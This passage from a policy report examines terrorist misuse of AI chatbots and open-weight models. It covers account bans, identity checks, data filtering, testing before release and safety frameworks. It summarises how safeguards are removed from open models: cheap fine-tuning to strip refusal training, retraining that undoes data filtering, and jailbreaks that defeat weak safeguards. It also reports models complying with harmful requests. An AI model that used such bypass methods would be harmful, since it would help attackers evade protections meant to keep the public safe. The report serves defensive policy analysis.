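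Finally, some plotters will move to privately run models, where no company can see what they do. But in the cases known so far, people who lost a hosted account mostly wanted another one, so it is worth finding out who is opening new accounts. Van Rootselaar went back to ChatGPT, and Boko Haram's units moved to new accounts and rival chatbots.

Reporting rules are of limited use when an attack follows within minutes of a warning sign. The man accused of the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University asked ChatGPT a practical question about his gun roughly three minutes before he began firing, and it answered. Only a refusal could have helped at that point. But his earlier conversations reportedly included suicidal thoughts, questions about what happens to school shooters in court and a question about when the student union was busiest. OpenAI identified his account only after the attack.

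### Identity checks

Most chatbot accounts require little more than an email address, so a banned user can open a new one in a few minutes. Companies can make this harder by comparing payment details, phone numbers, devices and writing habits across accounts. OpenAI found Van Rootselaar's second account once it had her name, which suggests that something in the account linked it to her. Proof of identity at registration would have made the link far easier to find, unless she had used someone else's documents.

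Requiring identification from everybody would do serious harm. It would shut out people without documents, expose dissidents and abuse victims, and create a store of passports linked to private conversations. Canada is already debating a milder measure, the age checks for social media users in Bill C-34. *Mark Carney's Plan to Check Ages of Social Media Users* (LeBrun, 2026) reports that a growing number of groups say these checks would harm vulnerable communities. Identity checks for chatbots would intrude more, because a company can establish someone's age without keeping a name.

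The bill also requires companies to use age-check information only to establish age and to destroy it afterwards. This is a sensible privacy protection, but it means companies cannot use age checks to catch returning users, because they keep no information to compare with a new account.

Identity checks are better used to restrict particular abilities. A company can let anyone ask its chatbot most questions and require proof of name and employer only for certain requests, such as a demolition engineer's request for detailed technical help with explosives. Far fewer people would have to identify themselves, and those who did would get access to the restricted help. A company could also ask for identification when it lets a banned user back after an appeal. Neither measure would stop an organised group whose helpers can pass the checks. The Islamic State contacts who helped Boko Haram with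 its subscriptions could have shown identification too, although that would have given the police a name to investigate.

### Sharing warnings between companies

A Canadian police source told Mother Jones that OpenAI's ban looked like an attempt to limit corporate risk: "Better to cut ties and have the person go use some alternative chatbot." Unless companies warn each other, a ban does little more than move the risk to another company. O'Leary offered to help the industry agree on best practices for referrals, which would make companies' decisions more consistent but would not alert them to particular users.

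Companies could share several kinds of information, some of which intrude on privacy far more than others. Descriptions of how users get past safeguards involve no personal data, and developers could exchange them today. A list of people banned for planning violence is more intrusive, but companies can reduce the intrusion by exchanging scrambled versions of email addresses and phone numbers, so that another company discovers a match only if the same person tries to register there. The shared database of terrorist videos works in a similar way.

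Such a list would not help with a plotter who spreads innocent-looking questions across services. In the earlier invented example, a company that saw all five of a user's telltale questions could put the chance of a plot at about one in 11. If the user asked two of them on one service, two on another and one on a third, no company could put the chance above about one in 10,000. To connect the questions, the companies would have to share information about vast numbers of people whose conversations look ordinary. That is too much surveillance for the benefit, at least where the only clues are harmless questions.

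Sharing bans also spreads mistakes. A wrongly banned user can now go to a competitor, but with a common list, one reviewer's error could shut him out of every major chatbot, and many people need these tools for work. Companies should therefore share only bans that a person has reviewed, delete them after a fixed period and pass on successful appeals at once. A company that finds a match should check its own evidence before acting. In the invented figures, with human review in both cases, using the higher threshold would wrongly add at most a dozen people a week to the list, while using the ordinary detector could add 1,200.

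The fusion centre that Hersman proposed would suit the hardest cases, in which intelligence agencies know a suspect's name and companies hold that person's accounts. But it would also give governments an easy way to get private conversations without a warrant. Any such body would need a rule requiring companies to search their own records and to disclose the contents only through ordinary legal process or in an emergency.

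## What open-weight release changes

Bans, conversation reviews and police reports all depend on a company that runs the model and can see how people use it. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with suitable hardware can run the model without that company.

Someone who runs a downloaded copy of an open-weight model needs no account, and no company logs the conversation. If the developer later finds a dangerous flaw, it can't recall the copies already downloaded. It can only publish a better version and hope that people switch, which a terrorist has no reason to do. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) treats these losses as permanent in its July 2026 analysis, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

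Legitimate users value open models for much the same reasons. A hospital can analyse patient records without sending them to an outside company, and a business can build on a model that no supplier can change or withdraw. AISI says some safety research, including its own, requires access to the weights. Open models can also be cheaper. In AISI's tests, one long simulated cyber-attack cost about $85 to run with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai. Counter-terrorism police could also use a local model to summarise seized propaganda that a hosted service might refuse to process.

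### Models that no longer refuse

Refusal training works by adjusting a model's weights, so anyone who has the weights can adjust them again. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025), a Drexel University study, cites a research team that removed most of the safety training from a 70-billion-parameter model for less than $200. Newer models are still vulnerable. The University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* reports that researchers modified 21 popular open-weight models and got past the built-in protections of all of them.

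Most people who want a stripped model don't need to do even that work, because others share finished ones. As of 9 September 2025, the repository Hugging Face had 8,608 entries with labels suggesting that someone had weakened a model's restrictions, according to the Drexel study. They came from 1,303 accounts and had about 43.1 million recorded downloads.

These counts are rough. The search terms included "roleplay", which also describes harmless games, and the search would have missed stripped models with innocent names. Downloads also overstate the number of users, since one person may download the same model many times. For comparison, a single popular unaltered model had 38.4 million downloads, and Hugging Face offered more than two million models. Stripped models were therefore easy to find but made up well under 1 percent of the models available. Five accounts served about 61 percent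 of the downloads of stripped models, and 20 accounts served 86 percent.

The study then tested 20 of the altered models and five unaltered ones on 50 unsafe prompts. On average, the altered models complied with 80.0 percent of the prompts and the unaltered ones with 19.2 percent. Larger altered models were not systematically more compliant than smaller ones. Many of the prompts concerned fraud, disinformation and breaches of Chinese or European rules, so the figures are only indirect evidence about terrorism. Tech Against Terrorism's July 2026 benchmark provides more direct evidence but included only two altered models, which complied with 89 and 100 percent of its requests. Third parties had made both, and anyone could download them from ordinary repositories.

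Removing a model's refusals sometimes damages its other abilities, so it may comply with a request but give a wrong answer. A bomb-maker who trusts a damaged model may injure himself rather than others. Public research still doesn't measure well how much technical ability a strong model keeps after its safeguards are removed. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* concludes that people can remove safeguards without sacrificing capability, because only about 3 percent of the altered models' responses were errors or nonsense. That evidence is too weak to support the conclusion, since the grading measured whether a model complied, not whether its answer was correct, and would have counted fluent but false instructions as full compliance.

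### Open models with their safeguards intact

Whether a model's weights are open matters much less before anyone modifies the model. Tech Against Terrorism found in July that open models were not consistently more or less safe than closed ones.

ADL's *The Safety Divide* seems to contradict this, concluding that open models fall short. It tested 17 open models on ten prompts, ten times each. A request for the synagogues in an Ohio city and the gun shops nearest to them produced harmful content in 44 percent of responses. A request about untraceable homemade guns and silencers did so in 68 percent.

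Open and closed models were less clearly divided than the title suggests. On ADL's 100-point scale, the open models ranged from 57 for Google's Gemma-3 to 84 for Microsoft's Phi-4, excluding one OpenAI model that refused almost everything. Of the two closed models tested for comparison, GPT-4o scored 94, but the newer GPT-5 scored 75, below Phi-4. ADL thinks GPT-5 scored lower partly because OpenAI designed it to give safe partial answers instead of refusing.

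The scoring was crude as well. Software searched the responses for words such as "weapon" and "bomb", which also appear in warnings and refusals. ADL added human review but acknowledges that some responses may still be misclassified. Many of the synagogue and gun-shop addresses were wrong, so those answers would have given an attacker little help, but they show that the models often failed to recognise an obviously alarming combination of questions.

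A bigger concern is that some of the most capable open models are released with weak safeguards. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI set it. In Anthropic's test of its successor, described in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), simple techniques defeated the model's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time but failed against Claude. Anthropic sells a competing closed model, so it has an interest in this result, but SaferAI also found weak safeguards in the earlier model.

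Someone who wants help from such a model may not need a copy with its safeguards removed. But these tests mostly concerned hacking, and a model that readily attacks a simulated network might still refuse to plan a bombing.

### How far open models trail closed ones

The delay between a closed model and an open one of similar ability gives governments and developers time to prepare. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this delay with an index that combines many tests. For each leading open model, it finds the first day a publicly available closed model had reached the same score. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

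The gap was longer in cybersecurity. In October, Lee and Barry estimated it at 6–7 months for the research group Epoch AI, in *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* (2026). They based the estimate on GLM-5.3, then the strongest open model on their cyber index. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights a few weeks later. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found it comparable to a closed model from June, a gap of about five months.

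Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists the best figure for models small enough to run on a home graphics card, an August 2025 finding that they catch up with the frontier within a year.

| What the estimate covers | Open model | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days | Raschka |
| Overall, American models, December 2026 | Ergo | 177 days | Raschka |
| Cybersecurity, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 months | AISI |
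| Cybersecurity, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months | Lee and Barry |
| Cybersecurity, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 5 months | AISI |
| Home hardware, August 2025 | Models that fit on a consumer graphics card | Up to 1 year | Epoch AI |

Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and the lag then grew by a day each day. Public tests may also understate the lag. *How far behind are open models?* puts it at roughly four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on tests with private questions, perhaps because developers train towards the questions they can see. Raschka also points out that closed developers may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models.

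None of these estimates measures help with explosives, poisons or attack planning, and AISI warns against applying its cyber results to other abilities. But Kimi K3.1 Pro matches the closed model Claude Fable 5.1 on Raschka's index, and Anthropic restricts Fable 5.1 because the underlying model could help people make known chemical and biological weapons. If Kimi K3.1 Pro is as strong in chemistry and biology as it is overall, people can now download that ability. Two models with the same average score may have very different strengths, but the match is a good reason to test Kimi K3.1 Pro's knowledge of those weapons directly.

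### The British and American assessment of Kimi K3

Governments have examined some open models for dangerous abilities, mainly hacking. UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly assessed Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). They published the assessment on 23 July 2026, a week after Moonshot launched the model as a hosted service and four days before the company's deadline for publishing the weights.

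The main test was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network with about 20 machines, which would have taken a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. In a separate test on 41 software flaws, it never achieved the most serious kind of break-in, which the best models managed for 20 of the flaws on average. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this work.

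UK AISI and CAISI call the results preliminary because they come from only a few tests. The simulated network had no active defenders and was designed with a route for the attacker. The testers also switched off the American models' safeguards, so the comparison measures ability rather than what an ordinary customer could get those models to do.

By December, Kimi K3.1 Pro performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks with stronger defences, though neither model completed the institute's hardest one. Martin (2026), in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*, reports that each successful attack cost about $42 and that Kimi, which the testers did not have to modify, refused none of the tasks.

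Terrorist organisations have no confirmed record of destructive cyber-attacks, so these results are weak evidence that terrorist hacking is imminent. They matter more as evidence about release decisions. In July, while Moonshot still controlled every copy of Kimi K3, it learned that its safeguards allowed offensive hacking. Four months later, Moonshot published the weights of a stronger model that refused none of the institute's hacking tasks.

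### Why size is only a partial barrier

A model has to fit in a computer's memory to run at a useful speed. Each parameter normally takes two bytes, so a model with eight billion parameters, the most common size in the Drexel study, needs about 16 gigabytes. A good home graphics card can hold that. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and would need about 5,600 gigabytes. Even compressed to a quarter of that size, it would fill 58 graphics cards with 24 gigabytes of memory each.

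Very few lone attackers could assemble such a machine, but the rest could use the model through an inference provider. Open release is commercially attractive partly because it reaches more customers this way. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers three days after unveiling Kimi K3 because it ran out of computing capacity. Publishing the weights would let other organisations serve the customers Moonshot could not.

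The police can ask an inference provider for its records. But Moonshot can't make the provider add filters, and a customer banned by one provider can look for the same model at another. A provider could also offer a stripped version on purpose. This seemed rare in October 2025, at least in the open market, where the Drexel study found one such model among the 529 on a large marketplace for hosted models. That check is more than a year old and would have missed any service that advertised only in private channels.

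A model's size also becomes less of a barrier to misuse as small models improve. Epoch AI estimated that models that can run on a home computer are about a year behind the best closed models. If that still holds, a home computer can now run a model comparable to the best closed models of late 2025. Such a model would be much more capable than the chatbots that Boko Haram's bomb-makers mostly used in 2023 and 2024.

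### Whether terrorists use open models

Some Islamic State supporters see advantages in local models. Broekaert and Clarke found a user on the group's main chat server recommending local chatbots because they would not pass questions to companies that might report him. He had noticed that some models refuse questions about bombs. Another user praised the computer code a local model had written. These conversations, which the researchers had collected by April 2026, show interest and some experimentation but no plot.

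Niccola Milnes and Rida Lyammouri, two analysts cited by Broekaert and Clarke, suggested that al-Qaeda's affiliate in the Sahel may already use open models to modify drones. They inferred this from improvements in the drones, but skilled people could have made those improvements with ordinary software. In its June 2025 magazine, Islamic State's Khorasan branch cautiously recommended a hosted chatbot with a reputation for privacy, so even security-conscious propagandists did not automatically choose local models.

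No publicly documented attacker appears to have relied on a model that was run locally or had its safeguards removed. The nearest confirmed use is by a supporter whom GNET found translating propaganda with an open-source tool. Boko Haram used a chatbot from DeepSeek, which publishes its models' weights, but used it as a hosted service.

This could mean that open models are a small part of the present problem. Hosted chatbots are free, need no installation and usually work better than any model a home computer can run. They also still give harmful answers to persistent users, as the GAO's tests showed, so a plotter has little reason to set up a local model.

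The known cases are too few to prove that local use is rare. ChatGPT appears in seven of them: Las Vegas, Israel, Pirkkala, Delhi, Tumbler Ridge, Florida and Vienna. Broekaert and Clarke describe the Vienna case, the April 2025 arrest of an 18-year-old Islamic State sympathiser. Even if these seven were a random sample of attackers who used AI, finding a hosted service in all of them would be consistent with up to about 35 percent of such attackers using local models. The sample is also biased towards hosted services, because their use leaves records with a company.

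Alternatively, people may move to open models as hosted services become stricter. So far, the people known to have lost an account have opened another or switched to a rival hosted chatbot. As long as one popular hosted service remains lax, most users will probably go there first. If all the large services became stricter, users would turn next to open models hosted by careless providers, and then to open models on their own computers.

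Organised groups are the most likely to switch to open-weight models. Boko Haram's trainers already supplied laptops and technical support, so individual fighters would not need to know how to set up a model. A teenager who confides in a chatbot for months is less likely to switch, especially if he doesn't expect anyone to read the conversation. The first reading therefore fits the present evidence better, while the second is a reasonable forecast for groups with technical help.

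Stricter safeguards on hosted services would still help if some plotters switched to open-weight models, but they would help less. Suppose, using invented numbers, that better safeguards block 60 of 100 plotters and 20 of those 60 switch to local models. The other 40 still don't get the help they wanted. But hosted services can no longer warn the police about the 20 who switched, and those 20 would probably be the most determined.

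Download counts can't show whether terrorists have begun using models with their safeguards removed, because nearly everyone who downloads such a model has some other purpose. Police could find out from seized computers by recording, in every terrorism case, whether a suspect's devices contained a local model, whether its safeguards had been removed, and whether the suspect had first tried a hosted service and been refused.

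## Measures aimed at the release and distribution of open-weight models

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) treats publication as the critical point because nobody can recall an open-weight model afterward. The most important checks have to come before publication.

### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

Refusal training leaves a model's knowledge in place, so the model can still answer dangerous questions if someone removes that training. A developer can instead keep dangerous material out of the training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, each on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They filtered out documents on fairly harmless topics that served as a proxy for knowledge of biological weapons.

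A keyword search flagged suspicious documents. The strictest version dropped everything it flagged, about 8 percent of the documents in the main stage of training. In a milder version, a second program restored harmless documents during the final stage. Filtering used less than 1 percent of the computing needed for training. The filtered models did no better than chance on one of the two main tests of the unwanted knowledge, and they did as well as an unfiltered model on unrelated subjects.

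To simulate an attack, O'Brien and colleagues then trained the finished models on the subject they had filtered out. Earlier safeguards usually fail within a few hundred steps of such training. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps, covering about 300 million tokens.

That is a big relative improvement, but 10,000 steps is not much work. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that reversing the safeguard would cost less than $100 in computing if the attacker already had suitable data. Its experiments used models that learn from protein sequences rather than text. Leaving viral proteins out of the training data made the models worse at predicting how viral proteins behave but hardly affected their performance on other proteins. Restoring the lost performance cost at most about $80,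 even for the largest model.

The data may be a bigger obstacle than the computing. O'Brien and colleagues point out that the documents and test questions they used cost more than $200,000 to produce. Few lone attackers could assemble similar material on real weapons, and anyone who could would probably need the model's help less. But once one capable person does the work and shares the restored model, others can use it without assembling the data themselves.

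*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, November 2026) presents a way to make filtering harder to undo. The researchers tested it on medicine, as a safe substitute for a dangerous subject. They filtered out medical documents and, at regular intervals during training, used some of them to push the model away from medical knowledge. For a model with one billion parameters, an attacker then needed about 20 times as much medical text to undo the safeguard as with filtering alone (2.1 million tokens instead of 0.1 million). By a rough calculation, one high-end chip could process 2.1 million tokens in about a minute. The advantage was only threefold for the smallest model tested, so it might be greater still for large models, but the largest model tested was tiny compared with Kimi K3.

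Partial filtering may achieve very little. When OpenAI trained its open-weight model gpt-oss, it filtered out hazardous biological material and roughly halved the text from several biology datasets. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, found that gpt-oss still did about as well on biology as a similar OpenAI model trained without these cuts.

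Filtering training data suits specialised biology because the dangerous knowledge is precise and comes from a small share of documents. O'Brien and colleagues contrast this knowledge with tendencies such as complying with harmful requests, which do not depend on particular facts. When other researchers filtered out toxic text, the resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise concludes that filtering seems to work better on broad areas of knowledge than on narrow behaviours.

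Filtering is much less suited to advice on planning a conventional attack, because that advice draws on everyday knowledge that any useful model needs. Explosives fall somewhere in between. A developer can filter out bomb-making manuals but not school chemistry, and O'Brien and colleagues did not test how much a model could infer from the remaining material.

A filtered model can also use dangerous information that the user supplies. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their models passages containing the answers, the filtered models answered well. They suggest that this adds limited uplift, because someone with a search tool could find and read the passage without a model. This seems to understate the risk from terrorism, because jihadist groups already have manuals, and Boko Haram's bomb-makers used chatbots mainly to apply such knowledge to the specific problem they were working on.

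Only the developer can filter the training data, and only before training. The protection then goes with the model to every country, but no government can require a foreign developer to filter. Filtering makes the model less useful to people such as vaccine researchers, whose work overlaps with the missing subject. A developer could check who they are and then offer them a hosted version that has the knowledge. Supporters of open models have good reason to support filtering, since it lets developers keep publishing weights. Leicht, in *Locked Down*, an essay on government control of AI, urges them to invest in separating dangerous abilities from general ones. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists shared filters as a priority, and these would spare smaller developers the expense of building their own.

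### Testing the model with its safeguards removed

A developer that publishes a model's weights should assume that somebody will remove the model's safeguards, so testing only the version that refuses harmful requests is misleading. In July 2026, Adam Hadley of Tech Against Terrorism called on developers to try removing their own safeguards before release and to publish the results. He wrote that he knew of no major open-weight release with such a test.

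In August 2025 OpenAI published a study in which Wallace and colleagues trained a copy of gpt-oss to stop refusing requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and it kept its other abilities. They then trained it to be as good as possible at biology and hacking, assuming that an attacker might have technical expertise and a computing budget of over a million dollars.

Overall, the altered model did no better than OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company rated below its "High" risk level. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) says that an internal safety group reviewed the tests and agreed that the altered model had not reached that level. Wallace and colleagues say the results contributed to the decision to release the original model.

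Hadley's claim was therefore too strong, but his complaint is partly justified. OpenAI tested its model on biology and hacking, but not on bomb-making, buying weapons or planning an attack. A developer could fill that gap by putting the questions from Tech Against Terrorism's benchmark to a copy of its model with the safeguards removed and having experts check whether the answers were correct.

The Swiss developers of a more recent open-weight model came closer to what Hadley wanted. Their October technical report, *Apertus 1.5* (2026), describes manual tests of every version they considered releasing, both the original and stripped copies. The tests cover explosives as well as CBRN weapons, and the developers run them in English, German, French, Italian and Serbian. They also give early access to outside testers, including Spiez Lab, part of Switzerland's civil protection office. A safety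 lead then recommends whether to release the model.

Even with a good test, developers must still decide how much danger is acceptable. OpenAI gave extra weight to whether gpt-oss would add to the harm people could already do with existing models, and Reflection AI compared Beam with Kimi K3 for a similar reason. This is sensible for a single release, because withholding a model achieves little if an equally dangerous one is available, but small increases in danger can add up over many releases. If each new model gives attackers 5 percent more help than the last, and every developer considers that acceptable, the help grows by about 63 percent after ten such steps. Developers therefore need an absolute limit on the help a model can give attackers, as well as a comparison with existing models.

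*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) treats testing a model after hostile retraining as a necessary step before open release. The developer does this work, and legitimate users face little more than a short wait. OpenAI's version of the test was expensive, but smaller developers can test a copy whose safeguards have been removed by simple methods. Governments cannot make a foreign developer run the test. They can run it themselves once the weights are public, which is too late to stop the release but may still help repositories and inference providers decide whether to offer the model.

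A developer that finds a serious problem at this stage has few good ways to fix it. *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models* (2026) reports attempts to delete particular knowledge and skills from finished models, using harmless examples. No single method worked on a finished model, withstood later tampering and left useful related skills intact. The developer may have to retrain the model on filtered data or keep the weights private.

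### Staged release and withholding the weights

In a staged release, a developer first offers the model as a hosted service, then perhaps gives the weights to vetted researchers, and publishes them only if the earlier stages go well. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) proposes tiers of this kind, with more openness for models whose developers have shown they can control the risks. A developer could also set a threshold in advance, such as not publishing the weights if a copy with its safeguards removed gives novices substantial help with a known biological weapon.

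A waiting period is useful only if bad findings can change the decision to release the weights. The waiting period for Kimi K3 lasted 11 days, and Moonshot then published the weights on schedule despite the British and American findings about the model's safeguards.

The case for strict limits is that a developer who withholds a safe model can still publish it a few months later, whereas publishing a dangerous one is permanent and lets other people build on it. The case is growing stronger as open models catch up with restricted closed ones. Limits imposed only after a terrorist had used an open model in an attack would come too late, because the model would already be widely available.

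The main argument against withholding a model is that it may not deprive attackers of anything. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) recommends that reviewers name the groups a restriction would affect, list what each could use instead, and determine which protections could be in place and by when. If Amazon had withheld Ergo, a terrorist group could have downloaded the stronger Kimi K3.1 Pro, unless it needed a model that was cheaper to run. American companies that wanted a domestic open model would have lost much more. Withholding Kimi K3.1 Pro would have made a bigger difference, but that was Moonshot's decision.

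Withholding weights makes more sense for CBRN risks than for conventional attacks. If a delay keeps knowledge of biological weapons out of circulation for six months, governments can use the time to extend the screening of commercial DNA orders, another priority in the Singapore Consensus. It is hard to think of a similar step they could take in that time against knife or vehicle attacks, and hosted chatbots already give much of the help that an open-weight model would with conventional attacks.

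National law can address only part of the problem because the strongest open-weight developer is Chinese. Özcan and colleagues found no common standard in July 2025, so one company could freely publish a model that another considered too dangerous. China might restrict access for its own reasons. Beijing has reportedly considered limiting foreign access to its most advanced models, according to a November report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China. If China did so, Western limits on open release would become much more effective.

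Withholding model weights would also hurt legitimate users more than any other measure, because they would lose the privacy and control that open models offer. Özcan and colleagues point to nearly 150,000 open generative AI projects on the software platform GitHub in 2024, with a surge of contributors from Asia, Africa and Latin America, though they concede that evidence on the economic value of open models is limited. Leicht worries more about power, and fears that security agencies will decide in secret who gets the most advanced AI. He would accept a good deal more misuse if more of the world could share in that technology, but he thinks governments will restrict open models unless supporters offer a convincing answer on safety.

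Tech Against Terrorism takes a position between these two. It is "not arguing for a ban on open models" but wants intervention when models are evaluated and distributed. Hadley values open models because they let institutions run capable AI on their own machines and under their own laws. But he thinks a controlled release, or none at all, may be proportionate when a model is very capable and its safeguards are easy to remove. In practice this is close to a threshold, and it seems the most defensible position. Most open models would fall below the threshold, and developers would have to justify publishing the few that did not.

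### Duties on repositories and inference providers

Repositories can remove stripped models after publication or limit who may download them. Because 20 accounts supplied most of the downloads that the Drexel University study counted, a repository could start by reviewing those accounts rather than every entry. Other people would upload replacements, but stripped models would be harder to find, which may be enough to discourage an impulsive teenager.

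Deciding what to remove is harder. If repositories search for words such as "uncensored", uploaders will stop using them. Hash matching would catch exact copies but could miss altered ones. A repository could instead run a short safety test on any modified model that becomes popular. But for a model such as GLM-5.2, whose safeguards were weak from the start, removing a copy with its safeguards stripped out would achieve very little if the original stayed online.

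Stripped models also have legitimate uses. Tech Against Terrorism needed two for its benchmark, safety researchers study them, and a police analyst or novelist may want a model that will discuss violence. Requiring an account and a stated purpose would preserve these uses better than deletion, although a terrorist can lie about their purpose. The strictest measures should apply to models that give accurate help with mass-casualty weapons, not to every model with weakened refusals. Supporters of open models can fairly object that copies of removed models will survive on other sites and in other countries. Removal can therefore reduce casual access but not control determined groups.

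Inference providers have more information because they know who is paying them. Hadley suggests checks on customers who run stripped models at scale. Renting enough machines to run a private copy of a model as large as Kimi K3 produces a noticeable bill, so a provider could ask these customers who they are and whether they plan to offer the model to others. These checks would affect few hobbyists and would not require reading anyone's conversations.

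These checks would be most useful against somebody who secretly runs a powerful stripped model as a service for others. They would miss a person who rents one machine for an evening to restore filtered knowledge to a small model, which may cost less than $100. Lowering the threshold enough to catch that job would also cover students and start-ups. A provider in a permissive country could ignore the duty, so governments would need partners abroad, especially in countries with large data centres.

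Tech Against Terrorism asks governments to track the spread of stripped models and treat it as a major national security concern. Tracking costs little, and it is worth doing because the best public count dates from September 2025. Repositories could help by regularly publishing figures on stripped models, including how many they removed and how quickly new copies appeared.

### Procurement bans and the House chairs' proposal

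A procurement ban stops public bodies, and often their contractors, from buying or using certain models. On 20 November 2026, two Republican committee chairs in the US House of Representatives, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, proposed one for Chinese models. According to *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), their report makes 12 recommendations, including barring Chinese-developed models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure such as power and water systems. The chairs also want an American open-weight programme, systematic testing of Chinese models and an "AI bill of materials", which lists the models inside a product.

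A narrower form of the idea had bipartisan support. *House China panel proposes ban on federal agencies using artificial intelligence tech* (Baksh and Friedman, 2025) describes a June 2025 bill that would have barred federal agencies from using AI from foreign adversaries. Extending the ban to contractors would affect many more companies.

The chairs worry mainly about dependence on China and cyber-attacks, not terrorism. They compare Chinese models with network equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which American carriers bought because it was cheap and which Congress later paid $5 billion to replace. They expect models to be harder to remove, because a company can adapt one, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin. The bill of materials is a reasonable response to that problem.

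The proposal would do almost nothing to stop a terrorist from using a Chinese model, because terrorists do not bid for federal contracts. The House Homeland Security Committee's report describes breaches at several South Korean banks and other financial institutions in September and October 2026. Public reports say the attacker used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. Restricting the banks' purchases would not have limited what the attacker could download. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, considers procurement bans possible but says it is "ultimately impossible" to ban the models themselves, according to a CNBC article reposted on Slashdot.

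The ban would burden legitimate users. The House Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash's Use of Chinese AI* (2026) includes a July letter to the delivery company in which the committee chairs acknowledge that Chinese open models can offer competitive abilities, lower costs and more customisation. Contractors would have to replace these models, and might choose an American one that refuses fewer dangerous requests, since a developer's country is a poor guide to its safeguards. Supporters of open models would rather see governments fund better alternatives. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) reports on a September bill that would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones.

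A government purchasing rule could help against terrorism if it applied to developers from every country and required safety testing. Governments could refuse to buy any open-weight model unless its developer had tested a copy with its safeguards removed, covering explosives and attack planning as well as CBRN weapons, and published a summary of the results. Developers who wanted public contracts would then have a commercial reason to run these tests before release, which would also benefit the model's other users. Developers who did not want those contracts could still ignore the rule.

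## Testing for terrorist misuse before release

A purchasing rule that requires safety tests works only if someone has decided which dangers to test for. So far, the largest developers have mostly decided this themselves in their safety frameworks, and lawmakers have built on their choices. None of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind has a separate threshold for conventional terrorism.

### How a safety framework works

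In a safety framework, a developer names a threat and sets a capability threshold, the level of ability at which a model would make that threat much worse. It then tests new models against the threshold and promises to add certain safeguards if a model reaches it. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with such policies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. The main benefit is that a company decides what is too dangerous before it has a finished model to sell.

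OpenAI applied this process to Astra, where the threat was cyber-attack. OpenAI's "Critical" threshold was the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, OpenAI concluded that the model had reached this threshold and needed stronger safeguards. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, the new monitoring requires about 20 percent more computing.

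But *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the company's 2025 framework, had pointed out that OpenAI had not yet worked out how to respond to a Critical result. OpenAI was still rewriting the framework in August 2026, when Astra was already close to the threshold. If a company sets a threshold without planning its response, it has to make the hardest decision when commercial pressure is greatest.

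Companies can also change their frameworks. Anthropic once promised to keep the risk from its models acceptably low whatever its competitors did. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, because Anthropic fears that pausing alone would let less careful developers set the pace. The company still promises to maintain its present protections against chemical and biological misuse. On 30 November 2026 it paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). A company can evidently be more cautious than its written promises require, but a government can't plan on such caution.

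### What the developers' frameworks cover

| Developer | Weapons with a threshold or limit | Explosives, conventional attacks and extremism |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (July 2026) | Chemical and biological | Tests for high-yield explosives and extremism, but no threshold |
| OpenAI (May 2026) | CBRN, with biology first | Tests for extremism as prohibited content, but no risk tier |
| Google DeepMind (November 2025) | CBRN | No separate risk area |
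| Meta (November 2025) | Any catastrophic scenario that the model could "uniquely enable" | Only if an attack is catastrophic and needs the model |
| xAI (November 2025) | Chemical and biological | Outside the numerical limits |

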